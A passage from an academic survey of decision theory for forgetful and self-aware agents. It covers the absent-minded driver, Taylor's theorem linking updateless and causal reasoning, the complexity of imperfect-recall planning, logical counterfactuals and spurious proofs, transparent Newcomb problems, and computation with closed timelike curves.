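This is highest at r = 1/3, where it is 1.8. Keeping to r = 2/3 gives only 1.6, so he wants to exit more often than he planned. His preferences haven't changed, and he has only reached a junction, as he knew he would. With perfect memory, a best plan stays best as the agent carries it out. The only plan he wouldn't want to change at a junction is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 at the bar.

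The review uses two policies at once. The new r applies to both junctions if he is at the first, but the 3/5 comes from the old plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, denied that there was any paradox. On their view, the driver controls only what he does at the junction where he is now, and he must take his behaviour at the other one as given. Suppose he continues there with probability q. The chance that he is now at the first junction is then 1/(1 + q), and his options are worth:

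- **Exit now:** 4q/(1 + q)
- **Continue now:** [(4 − 3q) + q]/(1 + q) = (4 − 2q)/(1 + q)

Continuing is better if q is below 2/3, and exiting is better if q is above 2/3. At q = 2/3, both are worth 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from the plan he made at the bar. He would have a reason to depart from any other plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein had considered this approach themselves but didn't accept that it was the only correct one. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why the driver should regard a change of mind as a single event that is no evidence of what he does at the other junction, where his circumstances are identical. Their question resembles the one that divides causal and evidential decision theorists over Newcomb's problem. They agree that the driver should commit to the best plan, and the dispute is about what reasoning at the junction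 supports doing so. They also suggest that the usual theory may not apply, because Savage requires states to be independent of acts, and "being at the second junction" depends on the act at the first.

In a blog post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai asks why the man doesn't just work out the best plan again at each junction and follow it. This is easier than Aumann and colleagues' method and always gives the right answer. A possible drawback is that it ignores the probability of being at the first junction, which seems like it should matter.

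### Trips and junctions

The plan is worth 4/3 at the bar and 8/5 at a junction. Grove and Halpern observed that, before leaving the bar, the man would consider 4/3 a fair exchange for giving up the trip, but he would refuse it at the first junction. Nine typical trips show where the difference comes from.

| Where he ends up | Trips | Junctions on each trip | Payoff | Total, counting trips | Total, counting junctions |
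|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exit | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Home | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Motel | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| All | 9 | 15 in total | | 12 | 24 |

The average is 12/9 = 4/3 per trip and 24/15 = 8/5 per junction. The trips that go badly have only one junction, so they count for less when he averages over junctions. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann and colleagues show that such shifts don't require a decision. If a car exits half the time at each junction, it leaves at the second exit on a quarter of its trips. A passenger who finds himself at a junction but doesn't know which one should raise that probability to a third if he averages over junctions.

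He could instead give every trip its original weight and divide it equally among the junctions on that trip. His chance of being at the first junction is then 2/3, and the average goes back to 4/3. But a driver who holds his other choice fixed would abandon the best plan, because continuing now is worth 5/3 and exiting is worth 4/3. This way of counting suits an evidential reasoner, who assumes that he will make the same decision at both junctions. His expected payoff is then 4r − 3r², the same as at the bar.

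Piccione and Rubinstein show how a mismatch can lose the driver money. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a road has one junction or two, and the driver always continues. At every junction, somebody offers him a bet that wins $1.10 on the short road and loses $1 on the long one. If he divides each trip's weight among its junctions, he thinks the short road has a probability of 1/2 and accepts. But on the long road he accepts twice, so he loses an average of 45 cents per trip. He would refuse if he gave every junction equal weight, which makes the short road's probability 1/3, or if he realised that accepting once meant accepting every time.

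### Taylor's theorem

Jessica Taylor proved in 2016 that the agreement between the driver's plan and his reasoning at the junction is general. Her essay is called *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. Its environments are like POMDPs that end in a payoff, except that the agent has no memory and can use only its current observation to choose an action. Updateless decision theory (UDT) here means choosing the best whole policy in advance. CDT+SIA describes a causal decision theorist who weighs each situation by how often it occurs, a rule known as the self-indication assumption.

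For a policy π, let F(s) be the expected number of times the agent is in state s. Let Q(s, a) be the expected payoff if it takes action a there once and follows π at all other times. The theorem is that if π is a best policy, then after any observation o it takes only actions that maximise

Σₛ F(s) × Q(s, a), summed over the states in which the agent observes o.

In the driver's case, F is 1 for the first junction and 2/3 for the second. Dividing each by their sum gives his probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5, and dividing everything by the same number doesn't affect which action is best.

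To prove the theorem, suppose the agent shifts a small amount of probability, ε, from action b to action a after observation o. Every visit to a state s then changes its expected payoff by about ε × [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)], and it expects F(s) such visits. The policy's value therefore changes by about

ε × Σₛ F(s) × [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)].

This leaves out the combined effect of shifts on two visits in the same run, which is proportional to ε² and so becomes negligible as ε shrinks. If a were better than b by Taylor's measure and the policy sometimes took b, a small enough shift from b to a would improve the policy, so the policy could not have been the best. For the driver, the sum is 4 − 6q, which is the slope of the plan's value.

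The proof needs small shifts, so the agent must be able to randomise. If the driver can only choose between always exiting and always continuing, neither policy is stable. If he always exits, he knows he is at the first junction, and continuing just this once would get him home. If he always continues, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either junction, so exiting is worth 2, more than the motel is worth.

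Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved a version of the theorem for decision trees in 1997, as a commenter on Taylor's essay pointed out. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* gives a counterexample to the theorem in which the agent's situations don't divide neatly into groups that look the same to the agent. For instance, an agent might recognise the first junction when it is there but be unsure at the second which one it has reached.

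Taylor notes that her environments can also represent Newcomb's problem if the predictor works by running a copy of the agent. The copy chooses first, and its choice determines whether the opaque box is full. Suppose the agent can't tell whether it is the copy or the original, and cares about the original's winnings either way. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if the agent is the copy and loses $1,000 if it is the original. The two cases are equally likely, so one-boxing has an expected advantage of $499,500, and a causal agent chooses it. The value-based learners that Bell and colleagues studied settle on two-boxing because they learn only from the original's choices.

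### Stable policies that are not the best

The converse of the theorem is false, since a policy can pass the test at every observation without being the best. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the motel 2. The driver should clearly always continue, but three policies are stable:

| Policy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Always continue | 2 |
| Always exit | 1 |
| Continue with probability 1/4 | 0.875 |

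A driver who always exits knows he is at the first junction. If he continued, he would exit at the second junction and get 0, so he exits now and gets 1. To reach the motel he would have to change both actions, and he considers only one at a time. The third policy is the worst possible, but it is stable because continuing and exiting are equally good for a driver who follows it.

The same thing can happen to an agent that never faces the same situation twice. Suppose a woman puts a key in one of two drawers at night and forgets which by morning, when she has time to open only one. Finding the key is worth 2 in the right-hand drawer and 1 in the left-hand drawer, which sticks. If she always uses the left-hand drawer, changing only where she puts the key or only where she looks would leave her without it. Taylor compares such cases to games between players with a common goal, who can also be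 stuck in an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another.

### Policies without memory

Tracking a belief in a large POMDP takes a lot of computation, so researchers have also looked for good *memoryless* policies, which respond only to the latest observation. *Effect of Eligibility Traces on Finding Optimal Memoryless Policies* (1998) reports that a standard learning algorithm had efficiently found the best deterministic memoryless policy in several test problems.

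However, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan showed in 1994 that a memoryless policy may do better if it randomises. For example, suppose a robot works in two rooms that look alike, one east of the other. It earns a point when it moves to the other room and loses a point when it hits a wall. If it always goes east, it earns at most one point and then loses one at every step. If it tosses a coin each time to choose between east and west, it breaks even on average, which is the best it can do without memory. A robot that remembered which room it was in would earn a point at every step.

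Piccione and Rubinstein give a proof, originally due to Isbell, that an agent, even a forgetful one, can gain from randomising only if it is absentminded. If no run uses an entry twice, the policy's value is a linear function of that entry's probabilities, so one of the pure actions is at least as good as any mixture. The woman with the key therefore gains nothing by tossing a coin. The driver can use his entry twice in one run, so the formula for his policy's value contains a p² term and can peak at a probability between 0 and 1.

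A counter is enough to remove absentmindedness. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) points out that a player who knows how many actions have been taken can distinguish any two situations on the same path. With a counter, the driver would get home every time.

### How hard it is to plan for forgetting

If we write out a problem as a decision tree, with a branch for every action and chance event, we can find the best policy for an agent with perfect memory in time polynomial in the size of the tree. This is consistent with the PSPACE result for POMDPs because the tree can be exponentially larger than the POMDP it represents. For a forgetful agent, the problem is NP-hard even when the tree is given. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) proves this for trees only three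 steps deep in which every decision point looks the same to the agent.

The difficulty comes from the formula for a policy's value, which for every forgetful agent is a polynomial in its action probabilities. The driver's is 4p − 3p². Tewolde and colleagues also show how to turn any polynomial in such probabilities into a decision problem with forgetting. Finding the best policy is therefore as hard as finding the highest point of an arbitrary polynomial over the same range, and such a polynomial may have many separate peaks. Finding an approximate answer is also hard. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that it is NP-complete to distinguish a problem in which some policy reaches a target value from one in which every policy falls short by a fixed margin.

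Stable policies of the kind in Taylor's theorem are easier to find. They are the points where, to a first approximation, no small permitted change raises the polynomial, so an algorithm can approach one by repeatedly moving uphill. It may then stop on a low peak, as the driver does when he always exits for a payoff of 1. According to the 2023 paper, it is NP-hard to find policies that are stable for an evidential reasoner, who changes all his choices in identical situations together. In the driver's problem, such a policy must be the best one because all the situations are identical.

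The 2026 paper compared algorithms on 61 problems. Some involved an AI system that can't tell whether it is in a simulated test or the real world, and others a system that must delete private information. A commercial program that guarantees the best policy finished only on tiny problems. Methods that look only for a stable policy could handle much larger ones. The fastest were versions of *regret matching*, which favours actions in proportion to how much better they would have done so far. They were often orders of magnitude faster than ordinary uphill search, and consistently found policies that were at least as good.

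## An agent that learns its own source code

An agent can get into trouble by knowing too much about itself. Suppose a robot reads its own source code. If the program is deterministic, the code and the robot's observations together determine what it will do. But to choose well, the robot has to compare that action with others that it won't take. In her 2020 essay, Jessica Taylor argued that the usual way of making this comparison is incoherent, and she blamed the assumption that what an agent sees depends only on its earlier actions.

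### The robot's question

In Taylor's example, a robot learns that its code is a program called A. It takes action X, although it believes that it could have taken Y. Later it runs A on the observations it had at the time, and A outputs X. The robot wants to know what would have happened if it had taken Y. This leads to a contradiction:

1. If the robot could have taken Y, there is a possible world where it reads that its code is A and then takes Y.
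2. The robot's code determines its actions, so in that world A outputs Y when given those observations.
3. What a program outputs on a given input is a matter of calculation, like 7 × 8, so it is the same in every possible world. A outputs X.
4. The world in step 1 is therefore contradictory.

Taylor rejects step 1 rather than conclude that the robot never had a choice. That conclusion would leave every deterministic agent with only one option, so a theory of choice would have nothing to compare. Each program computes only one policy, though different programs can compute the same one. A robot that would take Y on reading A has a different policy from the actual robot, so it must also have a different program, and it would have read that program instead of A. When the robot asks what would happen if it took Y, it wrongly assumes that it would still have read A.

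This has an odd consequence, as an invented example with two programs shows.

| | Action on reading "A" | Action on reading "B" | What the robot reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | X | X | A | X |
| Program B | Y | X | B | X |

Program B would take Y if it read A. But a robot that runs B reads B, so it takes X. The robot's action depends on its policy's entry for the code it finds, and which code it finds depends on the whole policy.

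No program can implement certain policies. Suppose an agent's policy is to work out what the code it reads would do and then do the opposite. A program for this policy, on reading its own code, would have to output something other than what it outputs, so an agent that always reads its true code can't have this policy. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant make a similar point in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on. If an agent always does the opposite of any prediction it hears, nobody can tell it an accurate prediction of its next action.

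### Which form of the assumption fails

The robot reads its code before it acts, so under the policy form of the assumption, the probability of reading A should be the same for every policy. On Taylor's account it isn't, because a robot can read A only if A computes its policy. The policy form therefore fails at the first observation. The action form still holds if someone forces the action from outside. If an engineer grabs the robot's arm and makes it do Y, the robot still read A beforehand, because A didn't produce the movement.

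The case resembles the keeper who reads the agent's policy before he places the tiger. One reader of Taylor's essay compared learning "my code is A" to learning that a perfect predictor's forecast always matches A's output, and Taylor agreed that the two are similar. But the agent's policy affects where the keeper puts the tiger, whereas the robot's policy is a product of its code, which programmers wrote. Inferring a different program from a different policy therefore means reasoning from an effect back to its cause, which is closer to conditioning than to intervening.

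No POMDP can represent this dependence directly, because the code is part of the starting state, which can't depend on the policy. *Embedded Agency* explains that this difficulty is easy to miss because anyone who writes down a decision problem and then tries different agents in it has already separated the world from the agent placed in it. Nobody has made that separation for a robot that reads its own code.

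### Supposing the impossible

An older response is to keep program A and suppose that it outputs Y anyway. This is a *logical counterfactual*, a supposition about what would be true if a calculation had a different result.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) explains that a causal reasoner defects against an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma because it holds the copy's move fixed, even though both moves are outputs of the same algorithm and so can't differ. The paper proposes that the agent instead consider what would happen if the algorithm output a given move everywhere it runs. The agent then compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and cooperates.

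Two decision processes that involve the same calculation are *subjunctively dependent*, a term that *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* takes from earlier work on decision theory. The dependence can be causal, as when one person works out a sum and tells another the answer. It can also exist when neither process affects the other, as with the two copies.

The 2015 paper conceded that nobody had a fully satisfactory formal account of these suppositions. Taylor doubts there can be one. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If A outputs only X, then supposing that it also outputs Y implies both that taking Y pays a million dollars and that it pays nothing. An agent can avoid absurd conclusions only by stopping before it reaches the contradiction, so more computing power makes the problem worse.

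Several readers objected that people think about impossible situations all the time without concluding that everything is true. One suggested deleting facts before adding the supposition. To ask whether the floor would be dry if a vase had not broken, we remove "the vase is broken" from what we know. This avoids the contradiction, but someone has to choose what to delete, and different choices can give different answers. The robot would have to delete much more than the fact that A outputs X, because it could run A and find out again. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* also favours erasing information until more than one action is consistent with what remains. This makes the question coherent, but the question is then about an agent that no longer fully knows its own code.

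### Spurious proofs

Until shortly before the essay, Taylor preferred *counterfactual nonrealism*, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. On this view, there are only the actions the robot takes and the observations it gets. But before the robot acts, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can still ask what each action would guarantee.

The agent asks this using *material conditionals*. A material conditional "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. This can lead an agent to choose badly in the *five-and-ten problem*, where it can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money.

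Suppose the agent knows its own code and searches for proofs about what follows from each action. If it proves that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". *Embedded Agency* shows how the agent comes to prove S:

- Suppose S has a proof that the agent can find. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
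- It gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is automatically true.
- The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that S is true if S is provable.
- By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, anyone who can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.

Given enough time to search, the agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5. None of its beliefs is false, but the claim that taking the $10 leads to nothing is true only because the agent never takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*, and further thought can't correct it.

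Searching for short proofs first helps in this simple case, because the proof that taking the $10 yields $10 is short. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict.

Probabilities don't remove the difficulty either. As *Embedded Agency* points out, conditioning on an action that the agent knows it won't take means dividing zero by zero. If the agent is slightly uncertain about its action, the conditional probability is defined, but the resulting choice isn't necessarily sensible. Suppose an agent is sure that it will turn left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It then expects a right turn to come with the other effects of damaged circuits, so it always turns left, even if right is better.

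Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, would give it real evidence. Demski and Garrabrant think this solves many cases but not all. They give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer might overlook a tiny chance of a random theft, but wouldn't hire a guard whose policy is to steal. A guard who learned about stealing only from random thefts would conclude that stealing is profitable. The self-driving car company made the same mistake when it tested careful driving on randomly chosen days.

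Another remedy is the *chicken rule*, under which an agent that proves it will take an action must take a different one. If its proofs are reliable, it can never prove its own action in advance, which blocks the spurious proof. But Taylor accepts that the rule has trouble with Troll Bridge, a thought experiment in which a troll destroys a bridge if an agent crosses it for a bad reason.

Her own account doesn't need such a rule. The spurious proof relies on the premise that the agent's code takes the $5. When the agent considers taking the $10, it supposes that it has different code, so the premise no longer applies and the agent can't conclude that it would get nothing.

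Taylor's main complaint about nonrealism is that its conditionals are useful only to somebody who doesn't yet know the action. Suppose an engineer with a faster computer has already worked out that the robot will take the $5. For the engineer, every statement that begins "if the robot takes the $10" is true, so the engineer can't use these statements to show that the robot chose badly. The robot has the same problem the next day when it looks back on its choice.

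### Different code means different programmers

Demski was unsympathetic to policy-dependent source code and doubted that it removed the contradiction. If the robot's code had been B, that would conflict with the process that led its programmers to write A. Taylor answered that if the code were B, the robot should expect to learn that they had written B. Something must have been different when they wrote it, and something before that, so the supposition has implications backwards in physical time. She thought these differences would eventually trace back to a difference in the starting conditions, the laws of physics, random events or the agent's place in the world.

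In a deterministic world, causal decision theorists must similarly choose between supposing a different past and supposing broken laws. The blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* describes a 2023 argument by the philosopher Gallow that they can avoid both, but expresses doubts about it. Taylor does not try to avoid both. Her supposition stays consistent because it allows the past or the laws to change, which is also what worries Demski most about it.

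Suppose an agent has faced the five-and-ten problem many times, with $10 always on the left and $5 always on the right. Its program turns left. To evaluate turning right, it must imagine a world where its program turns right despite all this experience. Demski pointed out that such a world might differ from ours in other ways. Perhaps programs that turn right after such experience mostly exist where this problem is very rare and turning right usually pays $100. If turning right pays $100 in 90% of those worlds and $5 in the rest, the agent values it at $90.50, so it turns right and gets $5.

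Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals are at least as strange. Suppose a program known to maximise money turns right. We could conclude that turning right maximises money after all, that the program has some other goal, or that it isn't a maximiser. A logical counterfactual keeps the program and its goal fixed, so it commits us to the first explanation, which Taylor finds the weirdest. She thinks an agent that plans to turn right on its 100th turn should expect to discover that its code isn't designed purely to make money.

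This is a better defense of her account's consistency than of the agent's choice. Demski was concerned about whether the imagined world has the same payoffs as the real one. It is strange to suppose that a calculation came out differently, but we can suppose this without also supposing that there is more money on the right.

Demski also described how the mistake could persist. His example involves many possible programs that normally turn left but have a built-in exception. The tenth, for example, turns right after at least ten turns if it has turned right no more than a tenth of the time. If one in ten of these programs is in a world with very large rewards, the agent will probably find one of those by about the tenth program. Whenever the agent has turned left more than 90% of the time, turning right would suggest that it is that program, so it turns right again. It would average at most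 $9.50 a turn instead of $10. Demski admitted that he was reasoning loosely, and nobody has specified such an agent well enough to check.

Taylor saw a similarity to the smoking lesion problem, because the more strange decisions an agent makes, the stronger the evidence that it came from a process that produces strange agents. She expected her account to have much in common with evidential decision theory, since both treat the kind of agent one is as a consequence of one's policy. Demski then found the idea more plausible, but still expected it to fail on his example. In that example, the agent has already seen the payoffs in its own world, but still chooses an action because it would be a sign of living in a richer one.

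They also disagreed about what the agent may take into account when it chooses a policy. Demski argued that an agent that ignores everything it has worked out can't know how programs behave, because finding out takes reasoning. Taylor answered that the agent should use its logical conclusions but set aside its observations. This treats logical uncertainty very differently from empirical uncertainty. Demski partly liked that, because attempts to treat them alike had failed, but it still felt wrong to him.

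### Changing only the decision

Another reader proposed a simpler answer based on Judea Pearl's account of counterfactuals. In the imagined world, the robot's code is A′, which is the same as A except that it returns Y in this one situation. The reader's research group had already built a programming language that can evaluate such counterfactuals. Taylor thought the basic idea was sound and called the proposal a specific version of policy-dependent source code, one that changes the code as little as possible.

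The result depends on when A′ replaces A. If the robot has A′ from the start, it reads A′, so an exception that applies only when it reads A never takes effect, as with program B in the table. If instead the robot reads A and someone replaces its program just before it acts, everything it has seen stays the same. It would value a right turn at $5 and turn left, so Demski's problem disappears. Both forms of the assumption hold because the replacement works like an engineer grabbing the robot's arm.

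But the late replacement also doesn't change any earlier prediction. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that studied A has already filled the box or left it empty, so the robot takes both boxes, as a causal decision theorist would. If the robot has A′ from the start, the predictor studies A′ and its prediction changes with the choice. Something must then have led the programmers to write A′, but Pearl's method doesn't have to explain what, because an intervention cuts the code off from its causes. A late change therefore seems adequate if nobody else has read or run the program, but otherwise the modeller must decide how far back the change goes.

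Taylor added that pasting special exceptions into a program might itself be a "stupid" way to act differently, which the troll at the bridge could punish. Her general account also does not determine which program to imagine, as she agreed when a reader pointed this out. She thought this made no difference in most decision problems, and that in some others one could assume a family of programs, but that theoretical problems remained.

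### What Taylor left unfinished

Taylor argued that policy-dependent source code was more likely than logical counterfactuals to lead to a finished theory, because logical counterfactuals contain a contradiction that further work cannot remove. She also expected analysis to be harder without the usual order of events, and suggested looking for simple kinds of environment where that order could still be assumed.

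In a later essay she returned to the five-and-ten problem using *linear logic*, in which using a premise can consume it. For example, a dollar spent on a candy bar at a vending machine is no longer available for gum. The agent has one "start" and can turn it into $5 or $10, but not both. It must take a bill before it can learn which choice its program returned, so it can't use this fact to decide.

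Suppose somebody nevertheless assures the agent that its program returns "five". Taking the $10 would then produce a contradiction, and because anything follows from a contradiction, the agent can prove that taking the $10 would get it a million dollars. An agent that picks the action with the highest guaranteed payoff therefore takes the $10, and the assurance turns out to be false. The same rule of logic made the $10 look worthless to the first agent, because that agent looks for a different kind of proof. Taylor acknowledged that this was essentially a known solution to the problem of spurious proofs, but she thought the new approach dealt better with problems of several steps and gave a more natural reason for using material conditionals.

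This work moved her back towards nonrealism, though not confidently. She had become less worried about how hard it is to judge other agents' choices, and more worried that policy-dependent source code needs a collection of deterministic universes instead of one. She later said the idea worked less well than she had thought when she wrote the essay.

### Agents that are unsure of their own policy

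Recent theories of embedded agents mostly avoid the contradiction by not assuming that the agent knows its own program. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes Self-AIXI, a variant of Hutter's ideal agent that is uncertain about both its policy and its environment. Another variant uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle answers at random when any definite answer would make itself false, as with a program that does the opposite of whatever is predicted of it. An agent with this oracle can consider worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself. A computer can approximate the oracle ever more closely, but the agent still needs unlimited computation, and it is unclear how it would handle improving its own program.

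Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to build agents that predict themselves and one another consistently. The agents' prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under such a prior, an agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other. An agent can therefore treat its choices as evidence about similar agents even if it has never seen any agent's source code. These agents follow evidential decision theory, much as Taylor expected hers to.

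These agents condition on their actions, so Demski's objection also applies to them. Suppose such an agent gives a weight of 99.9% to universes where it turns left for $10, and 0.1% to universes where it turns right. When it considers turning right, it conditions on doing so, which raises the 0.1% to 100%. If turning right pays $100 in 90% of those universes and $5 in the rest, the agent again values it at $90.50. This value would be the same if the initial weight were one in a billion, and undefined if the weight were exactly zero. Turning right would soon show the agent what its own universe pays, but if the universes where it turns right look bad, it may never do so and never find out.

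## When later actions really do change earlier states

The action form of the assumption still holds in the predictor's environment, on the driver's highway and for the robot that reads its own code. When it fails, an agent can see an effect of its own later action before deciding what to do.

### Seeing a choice before making it

The smallest example works like the lamp that lights on Monday if and only if somebody presses a button on Tuesday. An agent sees a bit (0 or 1) and then chooses a bit, and the two are always equal. A *consistent history* assigns values to both bits that fit this rule and the agent's policy.

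| Policy | Consistent histories |
|---|---|
| Always choose 0 | Sees 0 and chooses 0 |
| Always choose 1 | Sees 1 and chooses 1 |
| Copy the bit | Sees 0 and chooses 0, or sees 1 and chooses 1 |
| Choose the opposite | None |

So a policy no longer determines one distribution over histories, and may leave the outcome open or make every outcome impossible. Baumeler and Wolf (2015) use the same two cases in *The space of logically consistent classical processes without causal order*. When the agent copies, nothing determines the probability of a 0, which they call the causal-loop paradox. When it chooses the opposite, no outcome is possible. They call this the grandfather paradox, after the time traveller who kills his grandfather and so is never born to kill him.

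Randomising doesn't help much. Suppose the agent chooses 1 with probability p after seeing 0 and with probability q after seeing 1. The usual product formula assigns probability 1 − p to the history with two 0s and q to the history with two 1s. These probabilities add up to 1 only if p = q, meaning the agent ignores what it sees.

Changing the rule doesn't help either. If the agent always sees the opposite of what it will choose, a policy of copying what it sees has no consistent history, and a policy of choosing the opposite has two. Dourdent, Simonov and colleagues (2025), in *Paradox-free classical non-causality and unambiguous non-locality without entanglement are equivalent*, cite a proof that any loop that leaves some policy without a consistent history gives another policy more than one.

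### A million dollars in plain view

Newcomb's problem works the same way if we make the opaque box transparent too. The agent then sees whether the million is there before choosing one box or both. The essay *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* names the four policies. A one-boxer takes one box whatever it sees, and a two-boxer takes both. A conformist takes one box if the million is there and both if it isn't. A rebel takes both boxes if the million is there and just the empty box if it isn't.

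Suppose the prediction must always match the choice. No prediction about a rebel can meet this requirement. If a rebel sees the million, it takes both boxes, so the million should not have been there. If it sees an empty box, it takes only that box, so the box should have been full. Either prediction about a conformist would come true.

A predictor can avoid this by simulating the agent in just one of the two situations and filling the box if the simulated agent takes one box.

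| Policy | Predictions that would come true | Winnings if the predictor simulates a full box | Winnings if it simulates an empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxer | Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Conformist | Either | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Rebel | Neither | $0 | $1,001,000 |

Every policy now has exactly one outcome. As with the keeper who reads the agent's policy, only the policy form of the assumption fails. But whichever situation the predictor simulates, it is wrong about what the rebel actually does. A predictor that is never wrong would need either a loop in time or a guarantee that it never meets a rebel.

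### What happens to the agent that chooses the opposite

One response is to rule out such an agent. Dourdent and colleagues describe two versions. The philosopher David Lewis held that something a person can do given some facts may be impossible given more of them. For example, a time traveller can shoot his grandfather given that he has a loaded gun, but not given that his grandfather lived to have children. The physicist Igor Novikov proposed that events on a loop in time are always consistent, so something would stop the traveller.

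This conflicts with the principle that a loop somewhere else doesn't change what a device can do here, which Dourdent and colleagues call "no new physics". An electronic component that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 is cheap and reliable, but it would have to fail whenever someone connected it to a loop. Forbidding only the opposite policy also leaves the copying agent with two consistent histories. If we allow only policies with exactly one consistent history, the agent can look at the bit but can never use what it sees. An agent that reads its own code is less restricted, because it only can't do the opposite of what that code would do.

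The physicist David Deutsch proposed a weaker requirement in 1991, which Aaronson and Watrous (2008), in *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*, explain. Under Deutsch's rule, the *probability distribution* of the bit must reproduce itself, even if no single value does. Let r be the probability that the agent sees a 1. An agent that chooses the opposite then chooses a 1 with probability 1 − r, so the distribution reproduces itself if

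r = 1 − r, or r = 1/2.

In the grandfather story, the traveller is born with probability 1/2. He therefore goes back and kills his grandfather with probability 1/2, which leaves a probability of 1/2 that he is born. A solution always exists when there are finitely many states, because any process that moves between them with fixed probabilities leaves at least one distribution unchanged.

However, the agent sees one value and chooses the other in every run. The original rule required the two bits to be equal, but Deutsch's rule requires only that they have the same distribution. His model was partly an attempt to fit time travel into the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, where a traveller can arrive in a different branch of the world from the one he left. Deutsch's rule also doesn't determine r for the copying agent, because every value of r reproduces itself.

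Another response is *postselection*, which means conditioning on consistency. A coin toss determines the bit that the agent sees, the agent chooses a bit, and we discard every run in which the two bits differ. Anyone can do this with ordinary records, but it only changes which runs we count and has no effect on the past. In a world with a postselected loop, the discarded runs would never happen. The copying agent would see each value half the time. No run survives for the agent that always chooses the opposite bit, so its probabilities are undefined (0/0).

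The two rules can give very different results for an agent that is slightly unreliable. Suppose it tries to choose the opposite of the bit it sees but copies the bit by mistake 1% of the time after seeing a 0 and 2% after seeing a 1.

- **Deutsch's rule:** r = 0.99 × (1 − r) + 0.02 × r, so r is about 0.503.
- **Postselection:** Out of 20,000 runs, the agent sees a 0 in half and makes 100 mistakes, and sees a 1 in the other half and makes 200. Only these 300 runs survive, so r = 200/300, or about 0.667.

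The agent's mistakes stay rare under Deutsch's rule, but under postselection it makes one every time, however careful it is. A postselected loop would behave much as Novikov imagined. Dourdent and colleagues conclude that both models avoid paradoxes only by giving up either "no new physics" or the agent's freedom to act as it likes.

### Computing with a loop

A *closed timelike curve* is a path through spacetime that returns to its own past. Nobody knows whether any exist, but computer scientists have worked out what a computer could do with one if Deutsch's rule held.

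Aaronson and Watrous require every calculation inside the loop to be short, so that any gain comes from the consistency requirement. They do this because they reject the argument that the computer could run for as long as it needed and send the answer back to before it started. That argument ignores what would happen if someone received the answer and then changed the input, and a calculation that takes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years is hardly feasible just because the answer arrives early.

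Deutsch had already seen that this gain could be large. Suppose a lock opens with one number from 0 to 7, and the number is 5. A machine receives a number from the loop and tries it. If the lock opens, the machine sends the same number back. If not, it adds 1 (with 7 becoming 0) and sends the result back. Any probability on a wrong number would move to the next number until it reached 5, where it would stay. The only distribution that reproduces itself therefore puts all the probability on 5, so the machine receives the right number on its first attempt. The same would be true if there were 2¹⁰⁰ numbers. Aaronson and Watrous compare this to someone who travels back in time and dictates Shakespeare's plays to Shakespeare.

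*Quantum Computational Complexity in the Presence of Closed Timelike Curves* showed that a quantum computer with access to such loops could solve NP-complete problems with a polynomial number of operations. Aaronson and Watrous later showed that a computer with a Deutsch loop could solve in polynomial time exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

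To see why the loop is this powerful, take any such computation that ends in "yes" or "no". The loop carries a snapshot of the computer's memory, along with one extra bit for the answer. On each pass, the machine does one of three things:

- If the snapshot shows an unfinished computation, it carries out the next step and leaves the answer bit alone.
- If the computation has ended in "yes", it sets the answer bit to 1 and goes back to the starting snapshot.
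- If the computation has ended in "no", it sets the answer bit to 0 and goes back to the starting snapshot.

Suppose the correct answer is "yes". A snapshot with the wrong bit eventually leads to the end of the computation, where the bit changes to 1 and never changes back. The only distribution that reproduces itself is therefore spread evenly over all the snapshots in the computation, each with the correct bit. The machine receives one of these at random, carries out a single step and reads the answer. The computation also includes a clock that forces it to stop, so that no other snapshots can form a separate cycle.

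The loop can't do more than this because an ordinary computer with enough time could compute the loop's answer. The computer starts from any string of bits and applies the machine's rule as many times as there are possible strings. By then the sequence of strings must have entered a cycle. Every cycle gives the same answer, because Aaronson and Watrous count a problem as solved only if the answer is right under every distribution that the rule leaves unchanged. The calculation can take exponentially long, but the computer needs to store only the current string and a counter.

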